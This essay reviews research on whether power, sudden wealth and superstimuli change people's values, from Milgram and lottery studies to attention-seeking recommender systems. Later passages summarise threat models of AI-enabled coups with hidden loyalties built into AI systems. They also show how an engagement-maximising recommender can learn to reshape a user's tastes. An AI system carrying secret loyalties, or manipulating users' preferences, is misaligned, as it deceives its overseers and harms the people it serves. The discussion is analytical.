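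In much of the evidence, people seem to have kept their values but failed to act on them. Milgram's volunteers often sweated, trembled and argued as they went on pressing the switches, and almost nobody gave the highest shock when free to choose. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* treats this inner conflict as a typical part of obedience. Some of the seminary students who had walked past the man arrived looking anxious and upset. Such failures are bad for whoever needed help, but they aren't corruption in the sense that worries Dai, and the people who failed can still recognize what went wrong.

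Historians' work on Nazi officials suggests a different danger. Haslam and colleagues cite biographies that describe Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, as a committed believer. Milgram had thought his results supported the picture of Eichmann as a bureaucrat obeying orders without thinking, but Eichmann challenged his superior Heinrich Himmler when Himmler wavered over deporting the Jews of Hungary. A man who has come to think the killing is right will look for ways to continue after the pressure on him ends, when one who felt he was doing wrong might stop.

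Pressure may sometimes turn the first kind of person into the second. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when they have acted against their beliefs, and may change the beliefs to reduce the discomfort. In 1959 Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had students do an hour of very dull tasks and then paid them to tell the next person that the tasks were fun. On a scale from −5 to +5, students paid $20 later rated the tasks −0.05 for enjoyment on average, while those paid $1 rated them 1.35. The usual explanation is that $1 was too little to justify a lie, so the students who received it persuaded themselves that what they had said was partly true.

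A large replication by David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) has made this explanation less certain. Thirty-nine laboratories asked students to write essays in favor of raising tuition fees, and these students became more favorable to the increase than students who wrote about something neutral. But stressing that they were free to refuse made no difference, although the theory predicts that it should matter a great deal. So arguing against one's own view can shift it, but perhaps for simpler reasons than a guilty conscience, such as having thought of arguments for the other side.

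Milgram's volunteers may not have gone through the same process. Haslam, Reicher and colleagues found in *'Happy to have been of service'* that many volunteers later wrote to Milgram that they were pleased to have taken part. But he had already told them that nobody had been hurt and that the research was important, so they could approve of having taken part without thinking it right to shock a man who was begging to be let out.

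In ordinary life such a change would probably be slower and harder to notice. Suppose a loan officer's job is to read every appeal from people an AI system has turned down. She falls behind and starts upholding the system's decisions without reading the appeals. For the first month this bothers her. A year later she says that most appeals are a waste of time and that people should accept the system's verdict. If she would still believe that everyone deserves a hearing had her workload been lighter, her new view probably comes more from her workload than from anything she has learned about appeals. Her discomfort in the first month would then be a better guide to what she valued than her opinion a year later.

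The same tendency can improve people. Mark Alfano argues that praising people's character can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because adults who are told they are generous become more generous, and children who are told they are hardworking study more. Even if the praise is false at first, they may be glad of how it changed them.

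## What power does to people

Suppose a schoolteacher becomes mayor, and within three years she is steering city contracts to her brother. Holding office may have changed what she cares about. Or she may always have put her family ahead of the rules, but never had a contract to give away. Perhaps people who run for mayor are greedier than people who don't. Or she may have behaved well as a teacher because parents and the principal could punish her if she didn't, and nobody at city hall can.

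Power may change people's values, reveal the values they already had, attract people with bad ones, or remove their reasons for behaving well. Only a change in values could be the kind of corruption that most worries Dai, but giving people much more power would be risky if any of these effects were common. The effects can also occur together. Sturm and Antonakis (2013), in *Interpersonal Power*, write that power seems able to change people profoundly and also frees them to express themselves.

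Watching real leaders doesn't easily separate these explanations, because people who are already corrupt may be the ones who seek power (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015, *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*). Psychologists can avoid this problem by assigning power at random.

### Approach and inhibition

*Power, Approach and Inhibition*, by Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, proposed the theory behind much of this research. According to the theory, powerful people encounter more rewards and fewer threats, which activates a motivational system for approaching things. This system draws attention to rewards, lifts the mood and encourages snap judgments and unrestrained behavior. People without power face more punishment and constraint, which activates a system for inhibition that interrupts what they are doing and makes them watchful. For example, a boss with an idea in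 a meeting might blurt it out, while a new employee might check everyone's face before speaking.

The theory does not settle whether power changes people or reveals them. A less restrained person acts on their strongest impulse, which may be kind. *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2016) argues that power mainly makes people put more energy into the goals already on their minds, and that these goals more often concern their work than their pleasures.

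In an experiment that Guinote cites, Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) seated students in either a professor's chair or a visitor's chair and asked them to divide exercises between themselves and another person. In the professor's chair, students who usually tried to meet other people's needs took on more of the work, and students who expected favors to balance out took on less.

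Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern with moral identity, which is how much being moral matters to a person's sense of self. In a survey of working adults, those who felt powerful reported more self-interested behavior if their moral identity was weak and less if it was strong. In a laboratory experiment, students could each take up to ten points from a shared pool. Those who had just written about an ordinary day took about 6.5. Among those who had written about having power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and students with a strong one took about 5.5. If this is right, whether power makes people more selfish depends on the strength of their moral identity.

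Power could still change values slowly. In a 1972 experiment by David Kipnis, some student managers could raise workers' pay or fire them, while others could only persuade them. The workers were imaginary and all did equally well, but managers with more power tended to attribute the workers' efforts to their own control and thought less of the workers. Someone who spends years believing that other people work only because he makes them might well come to care less about them.

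### Remembering power

In DeCelles's laboratory experiment, participants recalled having power rather than being given any. Psychologists call this method priming, and many of the best-known findings about power come from it.

In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some students to write about a time they had power over someone, and others about a time someone had power over them. All of them then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. About 33% of those who wrote about having power drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backward to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others. Galinsky's team concluded that power makes people less likely to see things from another person's point of view.

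This conclusion has not held up well. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated the test in person and online in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*. Only one of their samples leaned in the predicted direction, and the combined result was compatible with no effect. A second experiment from the original paper held up even worse. 42 students read about a colleague who had a terrible meal at a restaurant a friend had recommended, then emailed the friend that it had been "marvelous". The students rated how sincere the friend would think the email was. Those who had remembered having power averaged 3.74, apparently forgetting that the friend didn't know the meal was terrible, and the others averaged 4.84. Ebersole et al. (2016) repeated this with 2,969 people and got averages of 3.75 and 3.80 for the two groups.

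Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010), in *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, reported five small experiments on Dutch students. In the first, some students rolled dice in private to decide how many lottery tickets they would get, and those who had recalled a time when they had power claimed more tickets. Other students judged whether it was acceptable to exaggerate travel expenses, and those who had recalled having power were somewhat stricter. No student did both, so the experiment didn't show any individual breaking a rule he had just defended. In three more experiments, students who felt powerful were harder on other people than on themselves about speeding, hiding income from the tax office and keeping an abandoned stolen bicycle.

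The last experiment reversed the result. Students who remembered having power they didn't deserve judged themselves more harshly than they judged others. Lammers and colleagues concluded that hypocrisy comes from a sense of entitlement. That is plausible, but several of the differences were only marginally significant. Diederik Stapel later admitted to inventing data for many of his papers, which is a reason to want independent confirmation even if this paper wasn't one of them.

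In 2017 Lammers defended the recall method, reporting that its effects depend on how easily people can remember a time when they had power. Someone who struggles to think of one may feel powerless. This could explain some of the failed replications, but researchers need to test it by measuring ease of recall and predicting the result in advance. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies that overall found no evidence that feeling powerful makes people care less about their reputations. Guinote judged that different ways of creating power in the laboratory generally have similar effects, but results that rely only on remembered power now deserve little confidence.

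### Leaders who could pay themselves

In their main experiment, Bendahan and colleagues had 168 Swiss business students act as leaders who divided points, worth two cents each, between themselves and anonymous followers. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students voted on what a responsible leader should do. About 81% chose the default option, 16% chose an equal split, and 3% chose the option in which the leader gained by taking from the follower.

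Each leader then made fifteen decisions in three stages. All the leaders started with one follower. The researchers randomly picked 72 of them to receive two more followers in the second stage and a fourth option in the third.

| Option | With one follower | With three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Leader 100, follower 70 | Leader 100, each follower 70 |
| Equal split | Leader 90, follower 90 | Leader 90, each follower 90 |
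| Selfish | Leader 150, follower 10 | Leader 150, each follower 50 |
| Very selfish | Not available | Leader 250, each follower 10 |

For the leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of making a selfish choice in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. For those who didn't, it stayed between 13% and 15%. Among leaders who had not voted for the selfish option, 47% of those with little power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with more.

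Power clearly changed what these leaders did, but it's harder to tell whether it changed what they valued. In a slightly simplified form, Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's satisfaction as

$$U(x) = L + \ell x - \theta(p)\max(x-n,\,0)$$

where $L$ is the leader's starting money, $x$ is how far he goes in taking more, and $\ell$ is what he gains from each step. The norm allows him to go as far as $n$. Beyond that, each step costs him $\theta$ in discomfort, and he will break the norm if $\ell$ is greater than $\theta$. The researchers assume that $\theta$ falls as his power $p$ grows, so that he minds less.

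The payoffs in the table offer another possible explanation. A leader with one follower could gain 50 points only by leaving that person with 10, while a leader with three followers could gain the same 50 and leave each of them with 50. Someone who hated to leave anybody with almost nothing might therefore take the points when there were three followers, without caring any less about other people. The effect of adding followers also narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the increase came in the third stage, when the largest possible gain tripled.

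The experiment gives mixed support to the idea that power reveals character. Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at the start, but power increased their selfish choices about as much as it did those of lower scorers. This fits poorly with DeCelles's finding that a strong moral identity protects people, although the two questionnaires measured different things. Power's effect did vary with testosterone, and was more than twice as large in leaders with high natural levels as in those with low levels.

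Mead and colleagues (2018) suspected that power makes people with high testosterone more narcissistic, and particularly more entitled. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) reports that their study linked high testosterone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. Researchers in both studies measured the hormone rather than administering it, so it may only be a marker for something else about these people.

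### Winners and losers of close elections

Researchers can use close elections to study how power affects real office-holders. A candidate who wins by a few votes is probably much like one who loses by a few, so later differences between them should mostly come from holding office rather than from the kind of person who seeks it.

Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig (2014) compared the declared assets of winners and runners-up in Indian elections, including very close ones. Winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points faster per year, and the difference was much larger for those who became ministers. In Britain, Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller (2009) estimated that serving in Parliament almost doubled the wealth of Conservative members but brought Labour members no clear financial benefit. The losers had run for office too, so greed among people who run can't fully explain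 why these politicians got richer. But the winners may have had the same values as the losers and more chances to make money, including legal ones.

A study in Zambia by Daniel Enemark, Clark Gibson and colleagues (2016) came closer to measuring a change in the people themselves. The researchers recruited politicians who had narrowly won or lost an earlier election and had them play games for money. Those who had held office were more likely to return generosity. Politics depends on exchanging favors, and they seem to have learned to do this in office. Because the same habit can support an honest compromise or a bribe, the result is evidence that office changes people, but it doesn't show that office corrupts them.

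Selection matters too, since government jobs can attract either honest or dishonest people. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) found that Indian students who cheated on a simple laboratory task were more likely to want government jobs. In Denmark, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found that students who wanted such jobs were more honest than their peers. A government's reputation for honesty or corruption may attract people who behave the same way.

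Some of the best evidence concerns officials who have lost a reason to behave well. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, and the federal government audits towns chosen by lottery. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) found that mayors who could run again misused 27% less money than those who couldn't. The gap was larger where voters had less information and courts were less likely to punish wrongdoing. Second-term mayors have also had longer to become corrupt, but the larger gap in poorly supervised towns suggests that incentives were an important cause.

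### Friendliness between equals

Much of ordinary decency may depend on what other people can do in return, just as the threat of losing an election can keep a mayor honest. Issawiki quotes an online commenter who suggests that human friendliness is largely "instrumental", a means of cooperating with people of similar power, and that it often breaks down when someone gains a lot of power. The commenter adds that an AI that faithfully copied typical human friendliness would also become unfriendly as it grew more powerful, even if nobody manipulated it.

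The prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, shows how this could happen. Suppose two farmers decide each year whether to help with each other's harvest. If both help, each gets a payoff of $R=3$. If neither does, each gets $P=1$. A farmer who accepts help and gives none gets $T=5$, and the one he cheated gets 0. Each farmer will help until the other cheats, and then never help again.

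Let $\delta$ be the weight a farmer puts on next year compared with this one, so that 0.8 means next year counts 80% as much. Cooperating forever is worth $R/(1-\delta)$. Cheating is worth $T$ now and $P$ every year afterward, or $T+\delta P/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}=\frac{5-3}{5-1}=0.5$$

A farmer with a weight of 0.8 values cooperation at 15 and cheating at 9, so he helps with the harvest whether or not he likes his neighbor.

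Now suppose one farmer hires armed guards. If cooperation breaks down, he can take part of the other's crop, so a breakdown costs him less than before. The more he can take, the more patient he has to be for cooperation to continue:

| Stronger farmer's yearly payoff after a breakdown | Weight on the future needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.00, which is impossible |

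Once he can get 4 without helping, he will stop cooperating however patient he is, because helping gets him only 3. His values are the same as before, though his neighbor may feel that he has changed. He was kind earlier only because it benefited him.

The model leaves out affection and conscience. Suppose guilt lowers the stronger farmer's payoff by $g$ every year, starting with the year he cheats his neighbor. The weight he needs becomes $2-g$. If $g$ is 0.5, he still can't be patient enough. If it is 1.2, a weight of 0.8 is just enough, and if it is 2 or more, he will cooperate even if he cares nothing about the future. So the outcome depends on how much he cares about his neighbor. This is hard to observe while the two are equals, because he would turn up for the harvest with or without a conscience.

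Some kindness clearly isn't instrumental. Parents look after babies who may never repay them. In a 2011 analysis of many experiments, Christoph Engel found that people gave away an average of about 28% of a sum of money when the recipient could do nothing in return, although more than a third gave nothing. But giving in these experiments may partly reflect what people think the experimenter expects. When John List (2007) changed the rules so that people could also take money from the other person, far fewer gave anything.

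### Power that doesn't need followers

Rulers have always needed other people. In August 1991, a coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group would not need to win those people over. The group could make AI systems that openly obey its leader, build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, or keep the most capable systems for itself.

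Governments could also stop depending on the public without a coup. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes, and that they will have less reason to serve them if AI supplies both the work and the revenue. Oil wealth is a rough precedent because it lets governments spend without taxing people much. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian.

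In the farmers' game, AI of this kind would raise the stronger side's payoff after a breakdown. It could also remove experiences that restrain or teach powerful people. The Zambian politicians apparently learned to return favors by dealing with others whose help they needed, and a ruler with an AI workforce might have no such dealings. Honest criticism seems to help too. Guinote describes a 2015 experiment by Burak Oc and colleagues in which powerful people divided resources more fairly after candid feedback from the recipients, and more selfishly after compliant feedback. A ruler whose assistants always agree with him would get only compliant feedback.

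Power is also harder to check when it comes suddenly. Someone who rises over twenty years makes small mistakes first, and colleagues and voters can see how she handles each promotion. Someone who gains enormous power in a month has no comparable record, and other people have little time to build courts or rules that could restrain her. A slow rise is dangerous too, because each small abuse may make the next one seem normal, but it gives others more chances to stop her.

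The laboratory evidence only partly applies to this situation. Bendahan's leaders received power suddenly, by lot, over followers who could do nothing about it. Their behavior is good evidence that many people with no special ambition will take more when they can, even when this violates a standard they have just endorsed. But none of them earned more than $98, and their power ended when they left the laboratory. Larger stakes would increase the temptation but also the harm, and a student who takes a dollar from a stranger may be horrified by the idea of starving a city.

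These experiments also measure little except greed. A person who already had all the money he wanted might instead use his power to impose his convictions. He might give generously in every one of these games and still do great harm if his convictions were mistaken. Guinote cites evidence that the more power chief executives have, the more their companies' actions follow their personal politics.

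## Sudden wealth and lasting abundance

Money, like power, frees people from having to please others, but it needn't give them command over anyone. If AI works as its makers hope, it could make many people much richer, some of them very quickly. If wealth itself makes people selfish or careless, an AI could corrupt them just by giving them what they asked for.

Psychologists began by asking whether abundance makes people happier. The answer matters for their values too, because someone whose pleasure in each gain soon fades may keep wanting more, and may give up things she used to value in order to get it.

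### The treadmill and its revision

*Hedonic adaptation* is the tendency of well-being to drift back toward its earlier level after life gets better or worse. In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell compared it to a treadmill. They argued that people get used to new circumstances, much as they stop noticing a smell after a while in the same room, and that they then return to a neutral mood and start chasing the next improvement.

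In a simple model, a raise lifts well-being by $\Delta$, and a share $\lambda$ of whatever fades wears off each year. If a share $k$ of the lift never fades, the amount left after $n$ years is

$$k\Delta + (1-k)\Delta(1-\lambda)^n$$

In the original theory, $k$ is zero. If $\lambda$ is one half, a lift of 8 points shrinks to 4 after a year and 1 after three years, and eventually disappears. If $k$ is instead one quarter, 2 of the 8 points are permanent.

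Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, concluded that the original treadmill theory was too simple. Most people are mildly happy rather than neutral, their usual levels differ, and those levels can change. In a German sample followed for 17 years, 24% of people were significantly happier or unhappier in the last five years than in the first five. How much people adapted depended on the event. Newlyweds soon returned to about their earlier level, widows and widowers took around eight years to come close to theirs, and people who became disabled hardly recovered at all. The result for newlyweds is only an average, and Replication Index (2026) points out that the theory can't explain couples who share happy lives for 50 years.

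### What lottery winners do

Rich people differ from poor people in upbringing, education and much else, so comparing the two groups doesn't show the effect of money. Lotteries allow a better comparison because chance decides which players win. But people who buy more tickets win more often and may differ in other ways, so economists studying one Swedish lottery compared each big winner with players of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets that month.

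The most famous lottery study was much cruder. In 1978 Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 22 people who hadn't won and 29 people paralyzed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness 4.00, the comparison group 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. The study is weaker evidence that fortune hardly matters in the long run than many psychologists took it to be. With only 22 winners, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Diener and colleagues calculated that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, a large gap. The winners also took less pleasure in ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. This finding is closer to a change in what people care about, but it comes from the same small sample.

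Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed thousands of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. The winners were still more satisfied with their lives. Stockholm University's *Does winning the lottery make you happier?* reports that they also tended to be happier, but that this effect was too small to distinguish from zero. So $k$ seems above zero for satisfaction and may be close to zero for day-to-day mood.

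Most winners did not transform their working lives either. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) found that a prize of about $140,000, nearly six years' disposable income for a typical Swede, reduced yearly earnings by 5.5%. The reduction lasted more than ten years and came mainly from shorter hours. Winners were no more likely than others to change their employer or occupation. Americans reacted more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) estimated that each extra dollar of unearned income reduced a household's earnings by about 50 cents. Working less doesn't necessarily reflect a change in values, since a nurse who drops a shift because she no longer needs the money may care about her patients and her free time as much as before.

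### Winners' politics and morals

Political views are a better test of whether values change, though they also reflect self-interest. Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green (2006) surveyed 342 American lottery winners and found that those with bigger prizes were more hostile to the estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that each $100,000 won raised support for abolishing the tax by 0.3 percentage points. Their paper, quoted in Bet On It's *How Does Winning the Lottery Affect Ideology?*, found little effect on broader views about social inequality.

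*Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (Powdthavee and Oswald, 2014) found a much larger effect by following British people from year to year. Among those who hadn't favored the Conservatives the year before, nearly 18% of people who won more than £500 switched to them, compared with 13% of those who hadn't won. On a scale from 1 (very strong Labour supporter) to 7 (very strong Conservative), a win of that size moved people about 0.13 points to the right. The study had only 541 such wins and no record of how many tickets people bought. The effect is also suspiciously large for so little money. If it grew in proportion to the prize, winning $100,000 would move someone about 1.5 standard deviations to the right.

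*Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) analyzed answers from 3,362 players in Sweden. The corresponding estimate there is 0.022, which isn't statistically significant. Winners became more opposed to taxes on capital, by 0.044 standard deviations for each $100,000 won. This effect appeared to fade as they spent the money, which suggests that they were protecting their winnings rather than adopting a new outlook. There was no significant change in their views on redistribution, their trust in other people or their belief that hard work brings success.

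The survey also included seven questions about whether various behaviors are morally defensible. Östling had suggested that people who can suddenly afford a vice will persuade themselves that it is harmless. The estimated shift in that direction was 0.005 standard deviations per $100,000, with a standard error of 0.015, so the true effect probably lies between −0.024 and 0.034. Even the upper end of that range is a tiny shift for a $100,000 prize. But if the effect grew in proportion to the prize, the upper end would mean that someone who won $1 million could shift by a third of a standard deviation, and very few players had won that much. The survey is therefore strong evidence that modest prizes don't make people's moral views more permissive, but it is much weaker evidence about very large prizes.

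### A thousand dollars a month

A regular income might affect people differently from a single prize. In one American trial, a nonprofit gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 others $50 a month. The recipients' political preferences largely stayed the same, according to *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients' well-being was higher in the first year and then fell back to the comparison group's level, much as the treadmill theory would predict.

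People who received a guaranteed income worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours less per week, according to early results quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024). Other adults in their households also worked less, and for every dollar received, a household earned about 29 cents less, according to Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026). Most of the extra time went to leisure, and a little went to travel and managing money. Education did not increase significantly overall, although younger recipients may have studied more.

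These are small changes, and other trials haven't found a general retreat from work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) found that the payments raised the share of people employed by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomized American trials, though only four of the trials paid 500 people or more. Most people in such trials know that the money will stop. A recipient who expects to need her job again in three years has a good reason to keep the job and the habits that go with it, so these trials can't show how she would live if she never had to work again.

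### Whether the rich behave worse

In 2012 Paul Piff and colleagues published seven studies that seemed to show richer people behaving less ethically. At a California crosswalk, nearly half the drivers of the most expensive-looking cars failed to stop for a waiting pedestrian, while every driver in the cheapest group stopped. In another study, people the researchers had prompted to feel high in status took about twice as much candy from a jar meant for children.

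The psychologist Gregory Francis replied that seven successes out of seven were implausible for studies of that size, and suspected that unfavorable results had gone unreported. The driving result has some independent support from Courtney Coughenour and colleagues (2020), who found in Las Vegas that the odds of a driver stopping fell by about 3% for every extra $1,000 the car was worth. But a Finnish survey published the same year found that disagreeable men were especially likely to own high-status cars, so the behavior of people in expensive cars may reflect their personality more than the effect of money on them.

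Broader tests mostly suggest the opposite. Martin Korndörfer and colleagues (2015) found, in large surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries, that people of higher social class were generally more likely to give to charity, volunteer and help others. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop delivered envelopes addressed to someone else, some visibly containing cash, to rich and poor homes in a Dutch city. Rich households returned more of the envelopes, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the financial pressure on poor households.

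Rich people seem to accept more inequality, but money alone doesn't appear to be the cause. In *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?* (Cohn, Jessen and colleagues, 2019), people made choices that affected the pay of real workers, and the richest 5% of Americans transferred less to the lower-paid worker than other Americans did. Among the Swedish lottery players, however, opposition to redistribution rose with ordinary income but not with winnings, and Brännlund and colleagues found that the difference was statistically significant. People who earned their fortunes may oppose redistribution because they believe that everyone gets what they deserve, or because they grew up among others who opposed it. Wealth that AI brought to people who had done nothing to earn it would be more like a lottery prize.

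### When everyone has plenty

Lottery winners still live among people who work, and a winner who gets bored can return to her job and her old colleagues. Her money also buys things that are valuable partly because others can't have them, such as the house with the best view in town. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch called these *positional goods*. They don't become more plentiful when everyone gets richer, so people who care about rank might compete for them even harder.

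In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren", John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher, and that three hours of work a day would be enough. He expected a painful adjustment, because people had evolved and been brought up to struggle, and he feared a widespread "nervous breakdown" among those with nothing to do. But he thought people's values would eventually improve. They would come to see the love of money for its own sake as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity", which society had tolerated only because it helped to end scarcity.

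Keynes's view reverses Dai's worry, because it implies that familiar conditions are the ones that distort people's values. He was roughly right about living standards but wrong about leisure, since full-time workers in rich countries still work around 40 hours a week. This may be partly due to the desire to feel superior to others, which he conceded might be insatiable. Many people also like their work, or at least prefer it to having none, which would help explain why Swedish winners cut their hours so little.

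The best-known evidence that abundance changes values comes from Inglehart's research on generations. He thought people give priority to whatever was scarce in their youth. In surveys in Western Europe from the early 1970s, people chose among national goals. Inglehart classed those who chose order and stable prices as materialists, and those who chose free speech and more say in government as postmaterialists. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one at first, but by the early 2000s the groups were about equal, largely because younger generations had replaced older ones. Harold Clarke and other critics argued that some of the shift came from the questions, because fewer people choose "fighting rising prices" when prices are stable. Inglehart answered that the differences between generations persisted through good and bad years.

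If he was right, adult lottery winners are the wrong people to study for the effects of wealth. Their values may have settled long before they bought their tickets, and a change might appear only in children who have always had plenty. Those children would have no earlier values to compare with their own. A grandmother who went hungry as a girl may think her grandchildren are spoiled, and they may think she is obsessed with security. Neither view is obviously corrupt, because each suits the conditions that produced it.

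Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world more extreme than any Keynes or Inglehart considered. A rich retiree today can still exercise, tend a garden or help raise a grandchild, all of which take effort. Bostrom asks what would happen if a pill kept people fit and machines were better at gardening and even at bringing up children. People would then lose most of their practical reasons to do anything, including the things they now do without pay. No lottery winner has been in that position, so we can't learn from studies of winners how people would respond.

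Bostrom thinks such a life could still be good. People could enjoy themselves, do absorbing things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals, as players do in a game. Some purposes would also survive because they depend on other people. If a grandfather wants his granddaughter to sing at his birthday, a machine with a better voice can't do it for her. This source of purpose seems the most reliable, since the granddaughter doesn't have to invent a reason to sing. But it requires people to keep wanting things from one another, and someone who has drifted away from her old friends, like the retired teacher with her simulated world, would have much less of it.

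## Superstimuli and systems built to hold attention

Wealth lets people have more of what they already want. Designers can also make imitations that people want more than the originals, and an AI that looks for whatever a person responds to most strongly could do so by accident. Biologists first studied this effect in birds.

### Eggs, beaks and exaggerated signals

The Dutch biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher, a kind of shorebird, would ignore its own egg and try to sit on a giant model egg. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill to get food. In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. The giant egg and the rod are *superstimuli*, artificial inputs that trigger a drive more strongly than anything the drive evolved or developed to respond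 to.

A chick responds to a few features, such as redness, thinness and contrast, and pecks more when it sees more of them. It doesn't seem to compare what it sees with a detailed picture of its parent. Relying on a few features works well in nature, where the reddest, thinnest thing nearby is usually a bill. Striped rods don't occur in gull colonies, so natural selection never weeded out the chicks that would have preferred one. If the response is roughly a weighted sum of the features, like the score of a linear classifier, it will keep rising as the features go beyond their natural range. The altered panda picture works by similar arithmetic, but with slight changes to thousands of values instead of a superstimulus's large changes to a few.

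Learning can produce the same effect. In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light with a wavelength of 550 nanometers, but not for pecking at one with a slightly longer wavelength. The birds later pecked most at about 540 nanometers, a color that had never earned them food but was farther from the unrewarded one.

### Food, slot machines and pornography

Processed food is the best-supported human case. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health had 20 adults live in a clinic for four weeks, eating ultra-processed meals for two weeks and mostly unprocessed meals for the other two. Both diets offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fiber and salt, and people could eat as much as they liked. On the ultra-processed diet they ate faster, consumed about 500 more calories a day and gained almost a kilogram, but they rated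 the two diets about equally pleasant. Soft, calorie-dense food may be easy to overeat whether or not it tastes better than anything in nature.

Slot machines clearly hold some people's attention, but it's less obvious which natural signal they exaggerate. They combine fast play with unpredictable rewards, which also keep laboratory animals pressing levers. In a 2009 experiment by Luke Clark and colleagues, near-misses felt worse to players than other losses but made them keener to continue, at least when they had picked the symbol themselves. So wanting to play can increase while enjoyment falls.

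Pornography is a looser comparison. It offers more novelty than any partner could, but much of the evidence that it harms relationships comes from comparing heavy and light users, who may differ in other ways. Joshua Grubbs and colleagues found that people who morally disapprove of pornography are more likely to think they are addicted to it, even when they use it no more than others. Their distress is real, but it suggests they still hold the values their behavior violates.

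Suppose a nurse starts watching clips of people losing their tempers over politics. The clips have captured her attention if she can't look away while they play. They have formed a habit if she opens the app every night without deciding to, and perhaps wishes she didn't. They have changed her values if she comes to think that people on the other side deserve contempt, and treats her colleagues accordingly even when her phone is off. She could lose more sleep from the habit than from the change in values, but the habit wouldn't corrupt her values.

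### How a recommender can change tastes by accident

A recommender system is software that chooses what to show each user, usually by predicting what they will click on or keep watching. Let $\theta_t$ be a user's taste in session $t$, and $x_t$ what the system shows. Her taste in the next session depends on both:

$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, x_t)$$

If $e(\theta_t, x_t)$ is her engagement in one session, the system tries to maximize the total over $T$ sessions:

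$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(\theta_t, x_t)$$

What she sees today affects what will engage her tomorrow, so changing her taste is one way to raise this sum, although the sum includes no term for it. A system that learns by trial and error can learn to do this even though no engineer intended it.

Suppose gardening videos earn 0.6 units of engagement per session from the nurse. Political quarrels earn only 0.4 for the first ten sessions, while she mostly dislikes them, and then 0.9 once she has acquired the taste. Over $T$ sessions, gardening earns $0.6T$. For $T$ of at least 10, quarrels earn

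$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.9(T-10) = 0.9T - 5$$

| Sessions | Serving her present taste | Reshaping it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 17 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 60 | 85 |

A system that plans only ten sessions ahead will leave her taste alone, but one that plans a hundred ahead will reshape it. The early losses from reshaping it matter less as the plan gets longer, because they occur only once.

Carroll and colleagues, who devised the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, proved a more general result. A system that can permanently switch a user to a taste that allows higher average engagement in the long run will always do so if it plans far enough ahead.

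Limiting systems to short-term optimization isn't a complete solution, because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that optimizes only for the next click will keep recommending clickbait, but one that plans further ahead may stop. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer-term planning partly for this reason.

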